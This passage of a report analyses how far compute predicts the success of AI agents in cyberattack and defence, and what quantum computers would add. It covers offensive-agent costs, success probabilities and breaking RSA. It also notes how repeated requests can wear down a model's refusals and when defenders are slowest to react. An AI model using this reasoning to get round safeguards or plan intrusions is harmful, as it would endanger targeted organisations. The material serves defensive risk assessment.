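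Equal allowances didn't lead to equal spending. Team Atlanta spent 77% of its $135,000, Theori 24% and Lacrosse 6%. Team Atlanta spent the most and won, but teams that spent more didn't always score higher. Fuzzing Brain spent more than twice as much as Theori and scored 27% less. Trail of Bits and 42-b3yond-6ug spent almost the same amount, and Trail of Bits scored twice as much. They divided the money very differently, though. Trail of Bits spent $21,100 on language models, while 42-b3yond-6ug spent only $1,100.

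Spending on models follows the final ranking closely, with only Theori and Fuzzing Brain out of order. This doesn't show that spending more earns more points, because high spending may partly be a result of doing well. A system that crashes stops spending, and a system that finds more flaws has more patches to write.

The objection is much stronger against claims about how much compute a team used than against claims about how much it had. A team that leaves three-quarters of its allowance unspent because its software can't use it is a good example of why equal resources don't guarantee equal strength. The 2016 racks are a cleaner case because the machines were identical. Even there, Mechanical Phish left capacity unused because its software couldn't start tasks quickly enough.

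Each contest also had only one final, which is too few to separate luck from skill. The organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge assigned projects to phases in no particular order. If the Wireshark project had come in the seventh phase, Trail of Bits and Theori might have kept scoring for days longer. Team Atlanta built most of its lead from the third phase onwards, when its rivals were failing, so a second final could have been much closer. Only 8.7 points separated second and third place, and a system could earn 15 by finding, patching and linking a single flaw perfectly. Team Atlanta's lead of 173 points is equivalent to more than eleven such flaws, so its victory is more convincing than the order of the teams behind it.

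Under the rules in DARPA's *Finalist Event Information* for the 2016 contest, a hardware failure would not automatically stop play. Two teams with identical racks could therefore have ended up, by chance, with different amounts of working hardware.

The contests also compared engineering teams rather than models. In 2025 all the finalists could buy access to the same commercial models and differed mostly in their scaffolding software, so the result is not evidence that one model is better than another. It is more useful for comparing organisations, which also have to build and run such software.

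Preparation wasn't fully equal either. DARPA reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave every team $50,000 in credits for developing its system, but Kim and colleagues say that teams could spend more of their own money. The teams also differed in size and in how much time their members had.

The ban on human help made software failures matter more than usual. An engineer at a company could clear a full disk and restart the system, perhaps within minutes, but a team in the final could lose days to the same fault. The gaps between the finalists would probably have been smaller with people on call.

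Even allowing for all this, there is little reason to think that equal hardware makes rivals about equally strong. On identical racks with the same fuzzer, Mechanical Phish exploited 15 programs and Jima only 2. Bugs in the systems themselves may explain part of that gap, but an outsider can't tell how many bugs a system has from its number of processors. The finalists were also the best of much larger fields, so randomly chosen entrants would probably have differed even more.

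The results don't show that hardware is unimportant. Every finalist had the same allowance, so there is no evidence of how a team would have done with twice as much. The gaps between teams are also unlikely to be the same size elsewhere, because these were new systems that had to run unattended for hours or days, and an experienced organisation would probably have removed more of the faults beforehand.

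## How far computing power predicts success in attack and defence

How much an organisation gains from having more hardware than its rivals depends on how well it can turn computing power, or compute, into successful attacks. It has to keep its chips working and free for the job, use them to produce tokens, and use the tokens for attempted attacks, some of which may succeed against a particular defender. Two organisations with apparently equal hardware can differ at each of these steps.

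### From chips to outcomes

Suppose two organisations, Alder and Birch, each own 1,000 AI chips. Each chip can perform up to 10^15 operations (additions or multiplications) per second, roughly the rated speed of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip.

| Link | Alder | Birch | Alder's lead so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips owned | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1× |
| Share working and free for this job | 80% | 40% | 2× |
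| Share of peak speed reached | 30% | 20% | 3× |
| Operations per token | 200 billion | 400 billion | 6× |
| Tokens per attempt | 50 million | 100 million | 12× |
| Attempts that succeed with nobody defending | 20% | 10% | 24× |

The number of successes per day is:

chips × share free × peak speed × share of peak × 86,400 / (operations per token × tokens per attempt) × p

Here 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day and p is the chance that an attempt succeeds. Alder gets about 415 successes a day and Birch about 17. None of the differences between them is larger than a factor of two, but multiplied together they give Alder about 24 times as many successes.

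Each difference has ordinary causes. Half of Birch's chips might be serving customers, training the next model, or waiting for a building with enough electricity. Chips in use also rarely reach their peak speed. A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, which leaves its arithmetic units idle much of the time. Good software can reduce this idle time by handling many requests together, so that they share each fetch. If a model is too large for one chip, several chips have to exchange results for every token, and a slow network delays them all.

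A model needs roughly two operations per token for each parameter it uses. Alder's model therefore uses about 100 billion parameters per token and Birch's about 200 billion. Many models use only some of their parameters for any one token, so a model's total size is a poor guide to how much computation it needs. The number of tokens per attempt depends partly on the scaffold. An agent that rereads a whole log after every command uses far more tokens than one that keeps notes.

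The success rate depends on the model, the scaffold and what the attacker knows about the target. An attacker who already has a Marlow Freight employee's password can skip searching the booking site for a flaw, which saves tokens and raises the chance of success.

These factors also affect one another. A larger model uses more computing power per token, but it may need fewer tokens or succeed at tasks that a smaller one always fails. Birch may therefore have good reasons to run the larger model.

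The defender can cancel Alder's lead. Suppose Alder's agent is noisy, and a security team stops 98% of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. Birch's agent is quieter, and the team stops half of its otherwise successful attempts. Alder is left with about 8 successes a day and Birch with about 9.

### What $10,000 buys on Zero Energy

AISI's results on Zero Energy allow a similar calculation for real models, based on cost instead of chips. The table uses the median times and costs given earlier. Help Net Security also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens.

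| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours | No success |
| Median cost | $168 | $429 | No success |
| Runs for $10,000 | 59 | 23 | Unknown |
| Successes at the observed rate | 59 | 23 | 0 |
| Time if run one after another | 38 days | 41 days | – |

The same money buys about two and a half times as many successes with GPT-6.2 Astra as with the model OpenAI released two months earlier. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest list prices per token of the three models. The blog Falcon Internet gives them as $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, compared with $10 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra. Spending $10,000 on Sol would therefore have bought the most tokens but, at its observed success rate, no takeovers of the network.

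The figures of 59 and 23 are approximate because the total bill depends on the mean cost per run, while AISI reports medians. A few very long runs could raise the mean well above the median. Costs vary even with the same model and network. Engadget reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run cost about $50, less than a third of the median.

Spending more money also doesn't make a single run faster, because an agent has to see what one command did before it can choose the next. With $10,000 and no limit on parallel runs, an attacker could start 59 runs at once but would still wait 15.4 hours for a typical one to finish.

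### Why price is an imperfect measure of compute

The $168 is based on OpenAI's public prices, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, an article on the Spanish-language technology site Diario TI. AISI tested a pre-release version of the model a few days before it went on sale, so the figure is what the tokens would have cost a customer. It doesn't measure how many operations the chips performed or what OpenAI paid to run them.

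The average price per token indicates what kind of tokens the agent used. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) lists GPT-6.2 Astra's prices as $8 per million tokens of new input, $0.40 for cached input and $40 for output. The median run used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, or $2.30 per million. At that average, at least 75% of the tokens must have been cached input and at most 5% can have been output. Processing cached text takes much less computation than processing new text.

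The price per token had also changed between the two models. Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6.2 Astra und Sol*, a German report on the launch, notes that input and output became 20% cheaper than for GPT-6 Astra, and cached input 60% cheaper. At the old prices, the median GPT-6.2 run would have cost between $237 and $245, depending on the exact mix of tokens. The total saving can then be split in two:

- From $429 to about $240, a factor of 1.8, because the newer model used fewer tokens or a cheaper mix
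- From about $240 to $168, a factor of 1.4, because OpenAI lowered its prices

Using cost as a measure of compute would suggest that the newer model needed 61% less compute, but the change in token use accounts for a saving of only about 44%. These figures assume that AISI used the September list prices for GPT-6 Astra. The rest of the saving comes from a price cut, which might reflect a more efficient model, cheaper chips or a smaller profit. Even the change in token use doesn't measure the change in operations, because OpenAI doesn't publish how many operations a token takes.

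OpenAI's tests outside security show a similar gain. Newsroom America reports the company's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Price cuts alone could not have brought the cost below 40% of GPT-6 Astra's, even if every token had been cached input. The new model must therefore have used fewer tokens or reused more of them, and OpenAI says in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that it needs fewer output tokens. These are OpenAI's figures for its own product, but AISI's independent cost figures for Zero Energy are consistent with them.

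Such gains have been normal for several years. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a study for the research organisation Epoch AI, measured the cost of reaching a given level of performance on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a rival with a quarter of the budget could catch up by using technology about six and a half months newer. This figure is only a rough guide, because the benchmarks don't include security, and falling prices can reflect cheaper hardware and competition as well as better algorithms. Cheaper tokens also help only if the cheaper model can reach the goal at all.

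### Renting compute

Many attackers and defenders own no AI chips and pay a provider for access to a model. Two customers with equal budgets may get different amounts of work from the same model.

A provider can limit how many tokens a customer uses per hour. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used about 4.7 million tokens an hour. Under a hypothetical quota of 10 million tokens an hour, a customer could do only two runs at a time, so the 59 runs would take about 19 days. Another customer with the same $10,000 and no quota could finish most of them within a day or two.

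Customers can also pay for speed. According to the-geek.ru's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol*, OpenAI's Ultrafast mode generates tokens up to 4.5 times as fast as standard mode but uses more of the customer's allowance. A $500 monthly subscription includes it for both GPT-6.2 models, and a $200 one includes it only for Sol. Ultrafast could cut a 15.4-hour run to 3.4 hours if the agent spent all of that time generating tokens, but only to 9.4 hours if it spent half of it waiting for tools and network replies.

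The provider also decides what the model will do for each customer. OpenAI has the model refuse a broader range of security requests from accounts it judges to be higher risk. It reports that in its tests of attempts to get round cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If repeated requests were independent, an attacker would need on average about twelve tries per answer from Astra and two or three from Sol. An attacker might do better by learning from each refusal, or worse if the refusals attract attention.

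EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the new models' stricter cyber safeguards may also interfere with some legitimate security testing. A well-funded company with an ordinary account might therefore get less help from the models than a smaller company whose account has fewer restrictions.

Finally, the provider can suspend the account. Suppose each attack has a 5% chance of leading to suspension. An attacker with money for 59 attempts, made one after another, would start only about 19 on average, and would have a 5% chance of starting all 59 and keeping the account. The attacker could open another account, so suspension mainly adds delay and cost. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own chips avoids this risk, but usually has to accept a less capable model.

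### The case for counting compute

Compute still matters. An organisation with ten times as much can make ten times as many attempts, attack ten times as many targets, or run each attempt for ten times as long. AISI found that longer runs helped on The Last Ones.

The effect of repeated attempts follows from basic probability. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all N of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

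1 − (1 − p)^N

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is small, the chance of at least one success depends almost entirely on N × p, where N is the number of attempts. Ten times as many attempts therefore make up for an agent that is ten times less likely to succeed, and an organisation with a mediocre agent and a large data centre can beat one with a good agent and little money. For example, an agent with a 1% chance per attempt is more likely to get in after 1,000 attempts than an agent with a 10% chance is after ten.

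Extra compute may help defenders even more. Suppose Marlow's booking site has ten flaws, and each search of the code has a 10% chance of finding any given one. After 20 searches, Marlow has an 88% chance of having found any given flaw, but only a 27% chance of having found all ten (0.878¹⁰). After 40 searches, the chance of having found all ten is 86%. An attacker needs only one flaw, so finding the last few matters a great deal to Marlow. Marlow can also search its own code without setting off alarms or risking a lockout, though somebody still has to fix the flaws it finds.

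Zero Energy gives this case some support. Diario TI reports that the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design and found no complete route to the goal. GPT-6.2 Astra found one in its fastest run, for about $50. At that price, an attacker could afford to try attacking hundreds of companies. However, the agent could probe the finished network, including a misconfigured router, while the reviewers checked a design.

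### When more attempts don't help

The bottom row of the table shows the main limit on the argument. If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is zero, then 1 − (1 − 0)^N is zero for any number of attempts N.

Testers can't prove that p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is exactly zero. If GPT-5.6 Sol had a 1% chance of solving Zero Energy on each attempt, a dozen attempts would all fail 89% of the time, but 59 attempts would produce at least one success 45% of the time. A record of only failures is therefore weak evidence that an opponent who can make far more attempts than the tester will also fail. Still, p may be zero on the hardest FrontierCyber challenges, where Irregular recorded no success for Astra or Sol.

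The formula also assumes that failures are independent. They often share a cause, such as a patch that the agent can't get round or a technique it doesn't know. To allow for this, suppose that a fraction q of companies have a weakness that the agent can exploit. At those companies each attempt succeeds with probability s, and elsewhere every attempt fails. The chance of at least one success against a randomly chosen company is then:

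q × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

However many attempts (N) an agent makes, its chance of breaking into a randomly chosen company can't exceed q, the share of companies it is able to break into. Suppose two agents both succeed in 10% of single attempts. The first has an independent 10% chance on each attempt at any company. The second can break into only 20% of companies, but succeeds in half its attempts at those companies. With more attempts, the first agent's chance of breaking in approaches 100%, while the second's never exceeds 20%.

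| Attempts on one company | Independent failures | Shared causes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 19% |
| 30 | 96% | 20% |

Someone who tested each agent once per company would rate them as equal. If each then attacked Marlow 30 times, the first would almost certainly get in at least once, while the second would probably fail every time. After about five attempts, the second agent's owner gains almost nothing from more compute.

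But if each agent attacks 30 different companies once, both break into three on average. When failures share a cause, extra compute helps less against one chosen target, but it helps just as much if the attacker will settle for any victim. Using several models or scaffolds can make failures less alike, because what stops one agent may not stop another. An attacker with $10,000 might therefore do better to split it between two developers' models than to spend it all on the one with the higher score.

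How much extra compute helps an attacker also depends on how the defender reacts. Running 59 attempts at once against Marlow would set off alarms faster than a single attempt, and an alarm from one could lead Marlow to block the other 58. Diario TI reports that Peter Haigh, of the National Cyber Security Centre, thinks attacks like those on Zero Energy would be detectable, but that detection helps only if defenders react in time. An attacker with a great deal of compute would therefore have a reason to use all of it on a Saturday night, when Marlow's contractor might not react in time.

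### Improving an agent with a small budget

An attacker can also use compute to improve the agent before using it. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), a Princeton-led team, studied this in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, the research behind the CITP article on the "bubble" of risk. The $36 of compute in that article paid for eight H100-hours.

The team tried five ways to use the time:

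- making repeated attempts at each task
- allowing more steps per attempt
- revising the agent's instructions after failures
- training the model further on its own successful attempts
- redesigning the agent's workflow

CITP reported a gain of over 40% relative to the starting rate, so an agent that first solved 50 out of 100 tasks would then solve more than 70.

Current models have long overtaken the one in that study, so the figure is mainly of historical interest. More recent work supports the underlying result that an agent can improve greatly without becoming a larger model. In the Feyospace work, further training raised a small model's score on CyberGym more than fivefold, on tasks much more realistic than those in the earlier study. An outsider who knew only how many chips the owner had could not have predicted the gain in either study.

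These studies also partly support the case for compute, because making the improvements took compute. An organisation with 10,000 chips can try thousands of such changes at once and keep the best. But the Princeton team's budget was so small that nearly any attacker could match it. The study is therefore good evidence that attackers with equal hardware can differ widely, but it gives little evidence of how far a very large budget could improve an agent.

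### Training compute as a legal threshold

Governments face a similar problem when deciding which models need oversight. They can't run every test on every model, so several have used training compute, the number of operations it took to train a model, as a guide. A common estimate is six operations per parameter for each token of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would need about 10^25 operations, which would take 10,000 H100s about a month at 40% of peak speed.

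In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend regulatory thresholds based on training compute. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, they argue, and a developer can estimate the amount before training begins, when no one can yet test the model. Regulators can measure it fairly cheaply, outsiders can check it to some extent, and a developer who uses less compute to stay below the threshold usually gets a weaker model. Heim and Koessler recommend using the threshold as an initial filter. Regulators would study models above it more closely and use the results to determine which safeguards each model needs.

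Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. Small models have repeatedly outperformed much larger ones. Better data, further training, tools and more compute at the time of use can all improve a model while adding little or nothing to its total training compute. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as algorithms improve. Hooker proposes thresholds that change over time, combined with other measures of risk.

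Much of the disagreement is about how much harm comes from the models a filter misses. If nearly all dangerous models are above the threshold, Heim and Koessler's filter saves a lot of work, and later tests correct its false alarms. If many are below it, those models are never tested. Cyber capability is a difficult case because improvements that take little computing power can have a large effect. The small model in the Feyospace work was probably well below 10^25 operations, so a threshold at that level would have missed its improvement. But it was still weaker than the best large models, which supports the view that the most capable attackers will usually be above the threshold.

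Laws still used computing thresholds in 2026, but with other conditions attached. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer can contest this, and the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 order set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, uses the same threshold. It counts later fine-tuning towards the total and reserves its heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

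These laws are closer to Heim and Koessler's filter than to a rule based on compute alone. They also address some of Hooker's objections by using other criteria and including fine-tuning, though a threshold set at a fixed number of operations will still become outdated.

A compute threshold can't replace testing. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra are probably all above both thresholds, but only the two Astra models solved Zero Energy. Training compute may help a regulator decide which models to examine, but it is a poor way to predict which of several models above the threshold would win.

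### When compute is a good predictor

Compute predicts the outcome best when the two sides differ in little else.

| Condition | Good predictor | Poor predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Model and scaffold | Both sides use nearly the same ones | One side is a generation ahead |
| Chance per attempt | Low, but above zero | Zero, or already close to 100% |
| Causes of failure | Differ between attempts | The same each time |
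| Target | Any of thousands will do | One particular organisation |
| Defender | Absent or slow to react | Locks the attacker out after the first alarm |
| Access | Each side controls its own chips | A provider can limit or suspend one side |
| Software | Keeps running and can use the extra chips | Crashes or leaves chips idle |

A criminal group that sends the same agent against thousands of small companies meets most of the conditions in the middle column. Doubling its spending will probably come close to doubling its victims, at least until it runs out of easy targets. A group that wants one well-guarded company's research mostly faces the conditions in the right-hand column, and doubling its spending might change nothing.

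If two organisations use the same model and one has ten times the tokens, the one with more tokens will probably do better at searching code for flaws, where it can make many attempts and nobody interferes. The extra tokens are much weaker evidence that it would win an attack-defence contest, where the defender reacts and teams lose points if their service breaks. If the organisations use different models, an evaluator should measure each model's success rate on the target before comparing budgets, because without those rates even a tenfold difference in compute leaves it unclear who would win.

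## What access to a quantum computer adds

More ordinary computing power mostly lets an attacker make more attempts. A large enough quantum computer would let its owner work out the secret keys behind most encrypted connections and digital signatures, which no realistic number of attempts on an ordinary computer could do. Nobody has built such a machine. Quantum computers would also help with other kinds of search, but much less.

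### Shor's algorithm and public keys

In public-key cryptography, each owner has two linked keys, a public key that they publish and a private key that they keep secret. Marlow Freight's booking site uses such a pair to prove its identity to customers' browsers. In RSA, a widely used system, the public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers, and anyone who finds those primes can calculate the private key. In RSA-2048, the product has 617 decimal digits. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different problem, the discrete logarithm, and uses much shorter keys.

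Peter Shor published a quantum algorithm for both problems in 1994. It turns factoring into the search for a repeating pattern. For example, dividing the powers of 2 by 15 leaves remainders of 2, 4, 8 and 1, and then the same four again, so the pattern has a period of 4. Raising 2 to half the period gives 4, and the numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15.

With a 617-digit number, the period is far too long to find by listing remainders. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1, so it can calculate the remainders for a combination of all the powers at once. Reading out the result at that point would give only one remainder at random. The algorithm therefore makes the possibilities interfere first, so that the readout usually gives a result that reveals the period.

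*Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) estimates that the best attack on RSA-2048 with an ordinary computer takes about 2^112 operations, or 5 × 10^33. The quantum attack in Gidney's *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (2025) takes about 6.5 billion Toffoli gates, the operations that use most of its computing resources. A Toffoli gate takes far longer than an ordinary operation, but the quantum attack needs so many fewer of them that this hardly matters.

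### Grover's algorithm and a 128-bit key

After a browser and a website have agreed on a temporary key, they encrypt their messages with a symmetric cipher such as AES, in which both sides use the same key. Shor's algorithm doesn't work on AES. The best general quantum attack is Grover's algorithm, which finds one right answer among N possibilities in about (π/4) × √N steps. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, so the search takes:

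(π/4) × 2^64 ≈ 1.45 × 10^19 steps

At an assumed microsecond per step, the search would take about 460,000 years. The steps must run one after another because each starts from the state the previous one produced. A microsecond is generous to the attacker, since every step includes running the whole cipher. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Google, allows 15 microseconds for a single Toffoli gate on a fast machine. Even if each step needed only one such gate, the search would take nearly 7 million years.

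Extra machines speed up Grover's algorithm less than they speed up an ordinary search. If M machines split the keys equally, each has 2^128 / M keys to search, and the time falls only by a factor of √M. A million machines would still need 460 years, and finishing within a year would take about 210 billion machines. Splitting the search helps less because Grover's algorithm starts slowly. After 1% of the steps, it has about a 1 in 4,000 chance of giving the right key, while an ordinary search that has covered 1% of the keys has a 1 in 100 chance of having found it.

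Users who want a larger security margin can switch to 256-bit keys, which AES already supports. Grover's algorithm would need about as many steps to find a 256-bit key as an ordinary search needs to find a 128-bit key.

### Why equal qubit counts can mislead

A *physical qubit* is a piece of hardware, such as a tiny superconducting circuit or a single atom. Its *error rate* is the chance that an operation on it goes wrong. At the commonly assumed rate of 0.1%, a calculation without error correction would probably fail within a thousand or so operations, far short of the billions that Shor's algorithm needs. Engineers therefore combine many physical qubits into one *logical qubit* and check it repeatedly for errors. The time for one round of checks, the *cycle time*, largely determines the machine's speed and ranges from about a microsecond for superconducting circuits to about a millisecond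 for atoms and ions.

Gidney's estimate shows how many physical qubits this protection requires. His calculation uses about 1,400 logical qubits at its peak. He stores 1,280 of them densely, at 430 physical qubits each, and keeps the other 131 ready for use, at 1,352 each. Including working space, the machine needs 897,864 physical qubits, which he rounds up to a million. One run takes about 12 hours, and the attack needs nine or ten runs, so it would take about five days.

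Webster, Berent and colleagues (2026), in *The Pinnacle Architecture*, calculate how many physical qubits a different design would need to break RSA-2048 within a month:

| Cycle time | Error rate of 0.1% | Error rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 microsecond | 94,000 | 53,000 |
| 10 microseconds | 193,000 | 82,000 |
| 100 microseconds | 1.0 million | 323,000 |
| 1 millisecond | 9.5 million | 2.7 million |

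The slowest, least accurate machine needs about 180 times as many qubits as the fastest, most accurate one. Machines with equal qubit counts can differ just as widely in speed. With a million qubits each, a machine with a one-microsecond cycle would take about eight hours, while one with a one-millisecond cycle would take nearly three months, even with a tenth of the error rate.

The connections between qubits also affect how hard a machine is to build. Gidney assumes a flat grid in which each qubit interacts only with its nearest neighbours. Babbush and colleagues point out that the design by Webster and colleagues connects each qubit to ten others, which is harder to build. They think a larger machine with simpler connections may be easier to make. Ivezic (2026) notes in *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates* that Gidney's estimate assumes a perfect grid, while a real chip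 will have some defective qubits.

### Falling estimates

*How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take 20 million qubits. In 2025, Gidney cut that estimate to under a million with the same hardware assumptions, and he saw no way to cut it tenfold again without changing them. The lower estimates of 2026 assume different hardware. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses atoms that lasers can move around. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) uses superconducting qubits that suppress one of the two main types of error.

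| Estimate for RSA-2048 | Physical qubits | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| Webster and colleagues, February 2026 | Under 100,000 | About a month |
| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | About 102,000 | 97 days |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | 22,593 | 3.1 days |

Cain and colleagues also describe machines with 11,000 to 14,000 atoms, but these would take years to break RSA-2048. The 10,000 in their title is closer to the number of atoms needed to break elliptic-curve cryptography.

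The estimate of 22,593 qubits assumes hardware that doesn't exist yet, in which each qubit suffers a bit flip, the suppressed error, only about once a century. UA.News' *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days* reports that Alice & Bob, the French company behind the study, has achieved 44 minutes between bit flips, which is about a million times too short. At one hour, the estimate would rise to about 45,000 qubits. The study had not gone through peer review, and Alice & Bob builds cat qubits, so it has an interest in making them look promising. Together, the estimates are good evidence that the necessary machine is getting smaller, but the lowest one is weak evidence of how soon anyone could build it.

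Quantum computers will probably break elliptic-curve cryptography first. Babbush and colleagues estimate that a machine with fewer than 500,000 superconducting qubits could find a private key on the curve that Bitcoin uses in 18 to 23 minutes. They withheld their circuits to avoid helping attackers, but published a cryptographic proof that the circuits exist. By June, *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026) had published circuits with similar results. An organisation that acquires a suitable machine will therefore probably have a program to run on it.

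### The machines available in 2026

In March 2026, Cain and colleagues wrote that the most advanced quantum processors had at most a few hundred physical qubits. Physicists had held 6,100 atoms in a single array but had not yet used them to compute. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications*, from November, reports that current devices have hundreds to a few thousand physical qubits.

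Customers can already rent time on some quantum computers through the cloud. At the end of 2025, these included machines with IBM's Heron chips, which had up to 156 qubits, and Quantinuum's Helios, which had 98. Gidney's attack needs thousands of times as many qubits, so access to either machine would bring an attacker no closer to breaking an RSA-2048 key.

### What attack tests exercise instead

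The AI agents in the tests described earlier did not need a quantum computer. They got in through flawed software, misconfigured machines and stolen credentials. They could even use the password hash they recovered on Zero Energy without cracking it. Some puzzles involve cryptography, but an agent typically solves them by finding a mistake in how someone used a cipher, which does not require a quantum computer either.

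Strong encryption wouldn't protect Marlow's booking site from its faulty upload form either. The attacker connects as any customer would, and the encrypted connection delivers the malicious upload along with the genuine ones.

In principle, Grover's algorithm could search for an input that makes a program fail. But each step would have to run the program on logical qubits, roughly one for every bit of memory the program uses. A program that uses one megabyte would need about 8 million logical qubits, compared with about 1,400 to break RSA-2048. Ordinary computers will probably remain better for finding software flaws for a long time.

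### Recorded traffic

An attacker can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once a suitable quantum computer exists. The strength of AES doesn't prevent this, because the recording usually includes the exchange in which the two sides agreed on the AES key. Shor's algorithm can break that exchange if it uses RSA or elliptic curves, so the attacker doesn't have to search for the AES key.

Whether this matters depends on how long the information has to stay secret. Data is at risk if:

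years of secrecy needed + years until the owner changes systems > years until the machine exists

Suppose Marlow's payroll data must stay secret for ten years, the company needs three years to change its encryption, and a quantum computer that can break the current encryption arrives in twelve. Payroll data sent in the last year before the change must stay secret until after the computer arrives, so it would be exposed too early. Tomorrow's delivery schedule would be worthless to an attacker long before the computer arrives.

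Even with a quantum computer, the attacker would have to choose what to decrypt, because modern web connections normally use a fresh elliptic-curve key each time. At 18 minutes per key, one machine running continuously could decrypt about 29,000 connections a year, a tiny fraction of what a large intelligence agency could record. Some older systems use the same RSA key to protect every connection to a server, so breaking that key would let the attacker decrypt them all.

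### Forged signatures

A digital signature proves that a message or program came from the owner of a private key. According to Babbush and colleagues, elliptic-curve signatures protect software updates, the start-up checks on computers, secure websites and remote access to cloud servers, among other things. An attacker who worked out a software maker's private key could sign a malicious update, and Marlow's machines would accept it as genuine. The same key might work against thousands of other companies.

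Unlike a web connection, a signing key often stays in use for years, so even a quantum computer that needed several weeks to break each key would be dangerous. But the attacker would still have to get the update with the forged signature to Marlow, for example by taking over the maker's download server, and a capable AI agent could help with that. Chip.pl's *Szyfrowanie bankowe może paść w 90 minut?* (2026) similarly notes that breaking RSA doesn't automatically give access to someone's bank account, because banks have other protections.

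If a software maker replaces its signing keys and its customers' machines stop trusting the old ones before a suitable quantum computer exists, an attacker cannot use the old keys to forge signatures those machines will accept. Protecting encrypted traffic is more urgent, because changing systems later cannot protect what an attacker has already copied.

### Moving to post-quantum cryptography

Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers but relies on problems that no known quantum algorithm solves efficiently. NIST, the American standards institute, published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024, one for agreeing on keys and two for signatures. A NIST draft, which Gidney supports, would discourage using vulnerable systems after 2030 and forbid it after 2035. He doesn't expect a quantum computer large enough to break them by 2030, but he doesn't want security to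 depend on slow progress.

Key agreement has moved to post-quantum methods fastest. Babbush and colleagues report that these methods already protect internet traffic, and major browsers use them by default with websites that support them. The browsers usually combine a post-quantum method with an elliptic-curve one, so an attacker has to break both. Pappalardo and colleagues recommend this hybrid approach during the transition.

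Signatures are harder to replace, because post-quantum signatures take up more space and some devices have the old verification keys built into their hardware. Nobody can move cryptocurrency to a safer system if its owner has lost the private key. Babbush and colleagues estimate that up to 2.3 million dormant bitcoins are vulnerable.

### When quantum access would be decisive

Access would be decisive if one side had a machine that could run Shor's algorithm on real keys while the other still relied on RSA or elliptic curves for something it couldn't quickly replace. On Gidney's assumptions, such a machine would need about a million physical qubits with an error rate of 0.1%, running reliably for days. A much smaller machine would be enough if cat qubits or movable atoms performed as their developers hope. The owner could then forge its rival's software updates or read the rival's recorded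 messages, and a better AI agent on the rival's side would not make the broken keys secure again.

Pappalardo and colleagues propose a smaller test that could give early warning, which is to solve a 512-bit discrete-logarithm problem on a quantum computer. Ordinary computers can already solve this problem, but a quantum computer would need all the components required to break RSA-2048. They estimate that it would take 6,656 cat qubits and 21 minutes. A public demonstration would be much stronger evidence of an approaching threat than an announcement of more physical qubits, because it would show that error correction works throughout a long calculation.

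A new algorithm that broke the post-quantum standards would make organisations that had already switched to them vulnerable again. If it ran on ordinary computers, the attacker wouldn't need a quantum computer.

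## Judging a rival whose systems cannot be tested

Hardware reveals little about a rival's strength, and a hostile state or a criminal group won't hand over its agents for testing. An outsider can still estimate what the rival could do, using models that anyone can obtain and the traces of past attacks. The estimate will be a range, and often a wide one. One way to produce it is as follows:

1. Write down the goal, defender, budget and time limit, as for any test, and the date the estimate applies to.
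2. Set a floor at what anyone could do with the best open-weight model.
3. Work out what the rival could add, such as a rented model, an unreleased model of its own, a better scaffold or skilled staff.
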